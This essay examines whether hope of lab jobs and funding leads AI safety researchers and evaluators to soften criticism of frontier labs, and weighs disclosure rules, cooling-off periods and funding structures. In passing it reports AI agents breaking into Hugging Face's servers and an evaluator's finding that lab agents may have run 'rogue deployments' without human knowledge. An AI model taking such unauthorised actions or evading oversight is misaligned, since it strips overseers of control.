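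This comparison needs to distinguish alarming statements that a lab's leaders agree with from those they don't. Alexander points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has discussed the risk of AI destroying humanity since 2013, before Anthropic existed. So an applicant to Anthropic agrees with him if she says that AI could kill everyone, but not if she says that Anthropic is reckless or should stop training new models.

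Suppose the first statement raises her chance of getting the job by one percentage point and the second lowers it by three. If the job is worth $600,000 more to her than her next best option, the first statement brings an expected gain of $6,000 and the second an expected loss of $18,000. If she has drafted a post that makes both statements, she would do best to publish only the first. Anyone who judged her candour by how frightening her posts were would not notice that she had left something out.

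Hoping for a job at a lab that warns about AI risk therefore doesn't necessarily make people quieter about that risk. It could still make them quieter about how the lab behaves, or about proposals to stop the lab. The effect should also depend on the employer. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Someone who hopes to work for him may have a reason to play down the danger.

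### People who might join

Someone who is keeping quiet to get a job has a reason not to say so at the time. The frankest account comes from Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018, joined OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. His *What just happened?* (2026) describes an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" among alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend.

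While writing the essay, Ngo reread a post from before ChatGPT that had challenged the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He calls his past self "sycophantic" and thinks he downvoted the post because he was scared that the field would alienate OpenAI.

He doesn't say whether he was already at OpenAI when he voted. If he wasn't, this may be a small case of anticipatory capture. If he was, it looks more like loyalty to an employer. He also remembers fearing for the field's relations with OpenAI, not for his own career. But he says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined.

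Ngo also describes a change in what he let himself believe. In 2022 or 2023, he heard Sam Altman argue that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer, because if algorithms lagged behind, a large stock of computing power would build up and a later breakthrough could use it all at once. Ngo recalls "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the stock of computing power that was supposed to be the problem.

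In an anonymous survey in 2022, Ngo would have sincerely endorsed Altman's argument. He resembles the debaters who came to believe the side they had been given, although by then he was an employee and no longer a job seeker. However, he now thinks that the field went badly wrong, and people who change their minds may remember their old opinions as more cowardly than they were. He gives other reasons for the silence too, including a strong habit of assuming good faith and a sincere belief that working with the companies would help.

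The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is a more reassuring example. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about the dangers of AI, and left in autumn 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. Between the two jobs, he published an essay about the move.

In it, Carlsmith gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any of the companies to try. He could imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

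Much of this is public criticism of a named lab, yet Anthropic employed him the following summer. By De Chiara and Schwarz's logic, his hiring should encourage other critics who hope to work at Anthropic.

It is unclear how much Carlsmith's example should encourage job seekers. He already had the job when he published the essay, although many of his opinions about AI had been public for years. Most of his complaints about Anthropic apply equally to its competitors. He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, and he did not want it to shut down unilaterally. Anthropic describes itself in similar terms, so a well-known writer who is alarmed about AI but gives the company qualified approval is an attractive recruit. A recent graduate who thinks Anthropic does more harm than good can't infer much from his hiring.

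Carlsmith thought carefully about his independence and negotiated terms for his writing before he started at Anthropic. He would need the company's approval to write about his work there, but could write freely about everything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would also keep the communications staff informally updated on his plans to write about AI. He sent them the essay before he published it. He expected that informal social pressure might still affect him, and said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

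He also acknowledged that a salary can be hard to give up and that shares could make him less willing to push for anything that would hurt the company's business. He planned to live in a way that would leave him comfortable if he quit or if Anthropic's shares lost value, but he accepted that some risk remained. He took seriously the worry that people outside Anthropic may become less willing to speak out against it because it employs so many safety researchers.

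Carlsmith said that he would not feel obliged to defend Anthropic or to speak up whenever he disagreed with it. Readers should therefore not take his silence about one of its decisions as approval.

Criticising one lab need not hurt a researcher's chances at its rivals. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left in 2024 and soon joined Anthropic, though nothing suggests that he spoke out to please his next employer. Similarly, the stock analysts in Lourie's study lost nothing by being pessimistic about their future employers' competitors. A researcher who wants to be employable at all the labs therefore has more reason to be careful than one who wants to work at a particular lab.

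The success of two critics can't show how often criticism keeps people from getting a job. Researchers would need to know who applied and was rejected to measure this, and the labs don't publish that information.

### The argument over speaking out

In 2025, people in AI safety argued at length on an online forum about whether researchers at the labs should say publicly that they would prefer a ban on building superintelligence. Supporters of the idea proposed that lab employees who privately favoured a ban should say so openly, and that those with influence inside a lab should press it to let staff speak out without retaliation. They wanted everyone else to praise those who spoke and to doubt the motives of people who joined a lab and stayed silent. They argued that politicians who never hear such statements from inside the labs will assume that the experts are content.

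Several lab employees replied by endorsing a ban or a pause under their own names. One of them, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, said they regularly expressed such views inside the company and faced little social penalty for it. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause but defended a colleague's right to call for an end to the race.

The most detailed objection came from a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who did not think a ban was politically realistic and did not want to campaign for one. The researcher also thought a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company. The researcher feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them, but did not fear dismissal.

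The hope of influencing a lab's decisions can keep people quiet even if they don't care about money. This motive is also harder to dismiss as selfish, because an employee who stays silent to keep her influence may do more good than one who speaks out, if she ever uses it. But she can give herself the same reason every year, and outsiders can't check what she achieved. 80,000 Hours' advice to become a high performer before criticising gives people who have not yet been hired a similar reason to stay quiet.

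A former OpenAI employee in the debate remembered having a vague fear of speaking publicly while working there. Looking back, this person often couldn't identify anything specific to fear, but had worried about angering people enough to be fired, even during a period of not caring much about staying. If this is typical, much of the fear could remain even if a lab promised never to punish criticism.

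Not everyone who stays silent is afraid. The DeepMind researcher asked critics to consider honest disagreement before they assumed corruption, which is fair, since many people at the labs do oppose a ban. Another participant had the opposite worry, that if the field began to judge people by whether they had made an alarming statement, some would exaggerate their opinions. In Loury's terms, the proposal would make silence damage a person's reputation among people who distrust the labs, even if the labs refused to reduce the penalties for speaking.

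### A letter that the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,100 people had signed by the end of the day, and more than 1,300 eventually did.

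The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted the option of slowing down later.

Amodei and several of his co-founders signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. A junior employee who signed was therefore agreeing with senior colleagues and, at OpenAI or Anthropic, with the company's official position. The letter is good evidence that working at a lab doesn't stop people from warning about AI, but since it doesn't criticise any of their employers, it is almost no evidence about whether they feel free to do so.

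Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's rough count of how many people at three of the companies had signed by that evening. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. Employees may have followed his lead, but Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, which could produce the same result. Many of those who didn't sign may not have heard of the letter on its first day, or may have jobs that give them no strong opinion about it, so most were probably not silenced critics.

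*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, lists 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24 per cent) as anonymous. That share is surprisingly high for a letter with so much support from management. Some of them may have feared online abuse or disapproval from a future employer more than their own managers. Counting only named signatories would have missed these employees, even though they agreed enough to sign. People who agree with a much harsher statement, such as the one against Anthropic in November, have more reason to keep their names off it.

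The letter's wording was deliberately mild. Mowshowitz, who supported it, thought it said about as much as it could while still attracting so many important signatories, and noted that it did not spell out the threat of extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "softpedaling". He objected most to the words "To realize AI's potential", which he thought treated AI as a good thing that only needs a little extra care. Of the letter's three reasons why the world might need to buy time, he considered "address emerging risks" the strongest, but he suspected that ordinary readers would take it to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while the signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought it was the right choice.

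Loury described the same use of vague language by people who fear for their reputations. But the organisers of this letter needed a text that people with different opinions could all sign, and The Decoder noted that the signatories' own comments showed how much they disagreed. Vague wording in a joint letter is therefore poor evidence that anyone censored themselves.

The individual statements are more revealing. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Both went well beyond the letter, under their own names, while working for a company in the race. But both blamed competition between companies or countries, and neither singled out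 OpenAI.

The year before the letter, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, one of the nonprofits that helped to organise it. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the letter. They may not have known about Encode's role, but those who did evidently did not think working with one of the company's critics would ruin them.

### A resignation and two colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, then resigned in early September and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race to get there first.

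Two people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account, Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers still had no reliable way to align AI systems.

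Hubinger's remark about the missing plan counts as public criticism of his own employer, made while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is strong evidence against the idea that lab employees can't speak out. In Nolan's account, however, neither Hubinger nor Marks repeated Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which is close to Anthropic's own justification for taking part in the race.

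The two employees may well reject Coxon's charge, since people who think their employer is irresponsible often leave. Their posts are what we would expect if employees of a lab whose leaders worry about AI could talk freely about the danger but not about the lab's blame for it. We would equally expect these posts if both employees were saying exactly what they think.

Coxon had unusually little to gain from either company when he spoke. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He criticised OpenAI even though he still owned shares in it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he was leaving the industry, so he did not need another lab to hire him.

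Within about six weeks, he went from signing a letter that blamed no company to accusing two companies. That change would be consistent with self-censorship that ended when he left. But he left because of these opinions, so leaving may not be what freed him to express them. The July letter's signers all signed the same text, so it is weak evidence of how harsh he would have been in his own words. A better comparison would use what he told friends and colleagues before he resigned.

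Coxon was also more measured in interviews than his most famous lines suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he feared what the race would make it do later. The Next Web notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. Coxon had little left to protect and still didn't accuse Anthropic of already cutting corners, so current employees who don't say it either are not necessarily hiding something.

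### Losses that follow people out of the door

People who leave a lab may still have money at stake there, as a threatened loss rather than an expected reward. The clearest example is from 2024, when OpenAI's exit terms for departing employees included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he quit that year, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI abandoned the terms later in 2024, after they became public.

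A threat of this kind can be much stronger than a hope because more money can be at stake. Suppose a former employee thinks that criticism carries a 10 per cent risk of losing $2 million. Her expected loss from speaking is $200,000, about eleven times the $18,000 that the hopeful applicant in the earlier example had at stake. She also already thinks of the shares as hers, unlike the applicant, who might never have got the job.

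A written threat is also easier to remove. Journalists can publish a contract, and the company can cancel it, but no document creates an applicant's hope and so none can end it. In June 2024, current and former lab employees published an open letter about such threats, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As AI for Less Suffering summarises it, they asked companies for four commitments:

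- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns
- a culture that allows staff to raise concerns with regulators and the public
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

None of the four would help someone who keeps quiet because she wants to be hired. Other companies besides OpenAI also faced complaints, and Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic. Anyone studying what former employees said in those years should therefore find out who had signed such an agreement before treating silence as a sign of satisfaction.

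### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved or what the three had done with it.

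Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Korbak answered that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

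The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have broken a rule about sensitive information while trying in good faith to help an investigation, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against people who had embarrassed it. An outsider would need to see what the three shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it to settle the matter.

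The researchers also said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees react to what they believe happened. Employees who believe OpenAI should become more careful with documents, while those who believe the researchers may also become more careful about what they tell an evaluator, so METR would learn less.

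An applicant who concludes from the dismissals that OpenAI punishes candour could hide her criticism, because she now thinks it would count against her, or she could lose interest in the job and speak more freely. Wang and Coxon had signed the July letter, and by mid-October both had left their companies. There is no sign that the letter led to their departures, since OpenAI's own chief scientist signed it too.

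### Whether safety money rewards alarm

Sceptics of AI risk make the opposite accusation, that funding encourages AI safety researchers to exaggerate the danger. Most of the field's donors give because they think AI is dangerous. A researcher who concluded that it was safe might expect fewer grants, and an institute that announced the problem was solved would have trouble paying its staff. The same reasoning suggests that people seeking jobs at the labs might play down the risk.

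Alexander answers a closely related charge, that AI companies spread alarm for their own benefit. Depending on the version, they want to make their products look powerful, distract from present harms, or win rules that only large companies can satisfy. He replies that outside experts are worried too, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". As evidence about the leaders, he cites a 62-page debate from 2013 in which Amodei, who did not work in technology at the time, discussed AI strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others.

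Some of this evidence also counts against the charge about donors. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 72 per cent of the researchers wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, though they were mostly academics and few are likely to have depended on AI safety grants. Several people also gave up money to raise the alarm. Kokotajlo put $2 million at risk and then started a nonprofit, which someone who wanted to profit from fear would be unlikely to do. Hubinger, who needs no grant from a safety donor, put the risk at over 10 per cent while working for a company whose business could suffer if governments took that estimate seriously.

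Estimates of the risk do differ between groups, however. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. People who have made AI safety their career often give much higher figures. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI and founded an alignment nonprofit, has spoken of a 50 per cent chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and Kokotajlo's figure is about 80 per cent. The questions were not identical, but the gap is so large that wording is unlikely to explain it.

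The charge would explain a gap like this, but so would a selection effect. People who think AI has an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone are far more likely to devote their careers to preventing it than people who think the chance is 5 per cent. Donors who share their fears then fund them. The field would end up more alarmed than the average AI researcher even if no one had adjusted an estimate to please a donor.

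The survey figures don't show whether working at a company makes people less willing to speak openly, because they combine researchers at companies with those at universities. Separate results would only partly answer the question, since these surveys ask how dangerous AI is, and employees of a lab like Anthropic have little reason to hold back on that subject. A more useful survey would anonymously ask company staff, academics and current applicants whether each named lab is acting responsibly and whether it should stop, and compare their answers with what the same people have said in public.

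## Rules meant to protect independence

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord with the White House. Many of the people who can audit a frontier lab could also work at one, so the auditors' contracts need a rule that covers people who have taken nothing from a lab but hope to work at one.

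Most definitions of independence cover money already received and shares already owned. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Someone who plans to apply to Anthropic next year could meet that standard. A stricter open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out any payment or other reward that depends on the findings. But that rule doesn't cover a job the lab hasn't offered, because the lab has attached no conditions to it, whatever the evaluator may believe about her chances.

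### What a declaration can record

The Forum's evaluation standard, AEF-1, also includes a checklist of possible conflicts. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the article on industrial selection, reviewed the checklist in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Its employment question covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the lab or a direct competitor, so an evaluator with a job offer from either can truthfully answer no.

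Bak-Coleman found a real case in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out two weeks before Anthropic's listing. One of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks is a link to METR's disclosures, so METR apparently told its readers more than the checklist required.

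He recommends the practice of scientific journals. PNAS, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. That rule would apply to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Because it covers only the period before submission, it would miss someone who worked on such a report and later left METR for OpenAI.

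American federal ethics rules treat an official as "seeking employment" as soon as she sends a company an unsolicited CV or responds to its approach with anything but a refusal. She must then stay out of matters that affect the company. If the company never replies to the CV, the restriction ends after two months. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule by asking whether anyone on the team has applied to the lab being evaluated, or discussed a job there, in the past year. Because the question is about actions, emails could later prove the answer false. Someone would have to enforce the rule, though, since Lourie found no disclosures in the stock analysts' reports he read, even though the analysts had a similar duty.

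None of these rules covers a researcher who plans to apply for a job at a lab in the spring but has told nobody. A form could ask whether she would consider working there within three years, but if four-fifths of junior researchers would honestly say yes, the answer would hardly distinguish one author from another. The question would also put researchers who answer honestly at a disadvantage.

### Whether declaring an interest helps

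In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the student guessed accurately, and others if the student guessed high.

| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
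| Rewarded accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| Rewarded high guesses, student not told | about $20 | about $17 |
| Rewarded high guesses, student told | about $24 | about $18 |

Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had added another $4, so the guesses still rose. Advisers earned more, and students less, than when the conflict was secret.

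Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest, and their further experiments in 2011 supported both. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it, and they may feel entitled to mislead someone they have warned. People discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A lab could apply this to its safety report by publishing a conflicted reviewer's assessment beside one from a reviewer with no stake in the lab.

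Later results differ. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first, as doctors have. The harm in the coin experiment is therefore a risk to guard against, but disclosure does not always cause it.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that when advisers could turn down conflicts of interest, many did so in order to have nothing to disclose. A researcher can likewise refuse a lab's grant so that she has no grant to disclose. She can't refuse the hope of a job there in the same way, but she could publicly promise not to join the lab for two years after assessing it.

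Disclosure also does nothing unless readers respond to it, and the evidence on whether they do is also mixed. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the government had, and they trusted company-funded trials less even when the trials were rigorous. But when John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) showed peer reviewers the authors' disclosures for about 1,500 manuscripts at a medical journal, the reviewers' ratings did not change.

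### Who may pay

Refusing money from a source can remove the hope of future funding from it, which no disclosure form would record. METR's rule on gifts from lab staff has become much stricter. In an undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the total stayed under half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR now cannot accept any donation made "by or at the direction of" a frontier lab's employees, according to its *Why donate?*.

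METR's staff therefore cannot hope for a windfall from Anthropic's employees, but METR gives up its share of that money. Barnes had written that fundraising already limited METR's recruiting to some degree, given how much labs pay.

As worded, the ban covers employees but not investors or former employees, and it does not address the hope of a future job. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR also uses "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses, which is in tension with the standard's rule against operational dependence.

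Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, deliberately accepts payment from the labs. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as in older industries. Apollo refuses pay that depends on results, refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a lab from that lab's evaluation. These rules guard well against bribery but less well against the pressure to win the next contract, which a lab can give to someone else without stating a reason. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same problem.

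Other organisations vary widely. Transformer reported in March that Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses corporate contributions from frontier developers and "does not currently accept" personal donations from their employees, which leaves some room for a change. CAIS, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on such gifts. An organisation without a rule can still hope to receive them, but it need not let that hope influence what it does. CAIS, for example, organised the statement against Anthropic.

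Funders also have conflict-of-interest rules. The summary Open Philanthropy published before it became Coefficient Giving gives examples such as having a spouse who is an executive at a grantee or making a grant to a friend. These ties already exist, whereas a grant officer who would like to work at Anthropic in two years has a weaker tie that is much harder to see.

### The charge that the evaluators are not independent

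The Forum's letter called for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) replies in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that most of the Forum's own members are not. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety groups.

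Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if the AI companies were BP and Shell and the charity between them and their evaluators were "Carboniferous Giving". He expects people to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold their shares. He thinks these answers miss the point, which is whether the public can trust the structure, whatever any individual intends.

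Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares METR to an accountant auditing people she has lived with or dated, which would normally be a disqualifying conflict of interest. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

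Members of the Forum who contacted Bak-Coleman pointed him to AEF-1, which was a weak answer because of its gap about job offers. A better answer is that his map shows connections but does not identify an assessment whose conclusion changed because of them. People who worry about AI would move between the few places that pay them to work on it even if none of them ever softened their public statements. The same network has produced findings that no lab would choose to advertise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

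Evaluators also need expertise. One with no link to the industry, its donors or its former staff would be easy to trust but might not know where to look for problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI gave its four outside assessors less access than Sam Altman had promised, but calls the assessors credible.

This is a good defence of the evaluators' honesty, but a weaker one of METR's rule, which sets a different test. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, METR's staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether, if METR published them, a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is broad enough to include a hoped-for job, if the evaluator writes it down. But the staff have to guess what an outsider would think. METR could instead show one random group of readers an assessment with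 the full details of the conflict, show another group the same assessment without them, and compare how much each group trusted it.

The best evidence that future dealings with the labs affect what METR publishes comes from its own *Frontier Risk Report*. METR stands by its conclusions, but it wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the exercise and some judgement calls. Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between labs. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR mentions these cuts while explaining how its need for good relations affected the work, though any careful author might cut such a claim.

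METR's own account of softening what it said to protect future access is the most direct evidence of this practice in the AI safety record. The softening was mild, and METR's candour about it counts in its favour. None of the rules on donations or shares would have prevented the softening.

Better publication rights help with a different problem, in which the lab itself softens the findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review, although it made no redactions and they changed no conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know that evidence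 is missing, which they would not know if an evaluator had left it out to stay on good terms with the lab.

An assessor that hopes for one company's favour might also have a reason to be too hard on that company's competitors. For example, Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not disqualify it on that ground. American heart specialists have a workable compromise for such cases, which lets a guideline panel member with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

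In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the United Nations admitted there were conflicts of interest on its AI panel after Byline Times described members' ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Delaying the job, or making it matter less

A cooling-off period directly reduces the expected reward from a future job. In the earlier example, criticism had an expected cost of $18,000 for a researcher who wanted a lab job. If she had to wait a year before joining, the job's advantage over three years would fall from $600,000 to $400,000, and the expected cost of criticism would fall to $12,000. A three-year wait would reduce that cost to zero.

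The bar also drives people away. An evaluator who sees a 30 per cent chance that she will move to a lab would expect to lose $60,000 from a one-year wait. Unless her employer makes up the difference, she may take a post without the restriction. The people with the best prospects at the labs lose most, and they are often the people employers most want for evaluation work. A long bar would also remove the incentive that made Kempf's rating analysts more accurate.

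Kalmenovitz and colleagues, who used pay just below a legal threshold to measure how much officials value their exit options, also estimated this trade-off for the American government. Extending the existing one-year restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Doubling the chance that a lenient regulator gets caught would halve leniency in their model and reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1 per cent. Stronger checking therefore reduces leniency about three times as much for each recruit lost, though the exact ratio depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The restriction looks weak partly because officials can escape it by keeping their pay down, so a ban that covered every evaluator would presumably do more.

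California, home to many of the labs and evaluators, voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job, so a nonprofit there could not simply write a cooling-off period into its employment terms. A legislature could impose one, or a lab could pledge not to hire anyone who had assessed it within the past year. A lab's pledge would need no new law and would leave evaluators free to join other labs, although competition law limits agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff.

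Higher pay achieves much of what a ban would. If the nonprofit in the example paid $300,000 instead of $150,000, the three-year gap would shrink to $150,000 and the expected cost of criticism to $4,500. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but it can't match the labs' shares. Giving 50 evaluators the raise in the example would cost $7.5 million a year, which the field can afford. The money would have to come from donors, whose own interests would then matter more.

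### Changing who pays, and leaving names off

In a pooled fund, several donors give to an intermediary that picks the grantees. This protects a critic from any single donor's anger. If a group's criticism of a lab leads donors to withhold $5 million from a fund with 50 equal grantees, the group loses only $100,000. But the other 49 lose the same amount each, and may ask it to be quieter next time. Never telling donors who received their money would weaken this pressure, though the fund would lose donors who want to know what they paid for. Keeping donors uninformed also fails to protect critics if the fund's managers hope to work at a lab.

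Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier labs pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. An evaluator would no longer depend on the one lab it was assessing. But if the Forum kept control, an evaluator that offended it could lose all its work at once. Assigning evaluators at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would be harder in AI because perhaps only a handful of organisations can do the work, and they specialise in different risks.

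Public funding lets researchers avoid relying on donors who own shares in an AI lab. METR already receives some public money, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. But governments have reasons to please AI companies, such as attracting investment, and can cut a budget after an election. Publicly paid researchers can also still hope for jobs in industry. The patent examiners and prosecutors who were lenient towards possible employers were all public employees.

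Anonymous testimony is the easiest safeguard to provide against a lost job, but its protection depends on how hard the researcher is to identify. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the lab will identify her, her expected cost falls from $18,000 to $1,800. The chance is far higher if only five people could have known the fact she reveals. Her statement is also less useful without her name, because readers can't judge her expertise or notice a grudge. It becomes more useful if an intermediary confirms that she holds the job she describes, or if a journalist or regulator questions her. But she still gets no credit for being right, and anonymity doesn't help if she has already talked herself out of her opinion.
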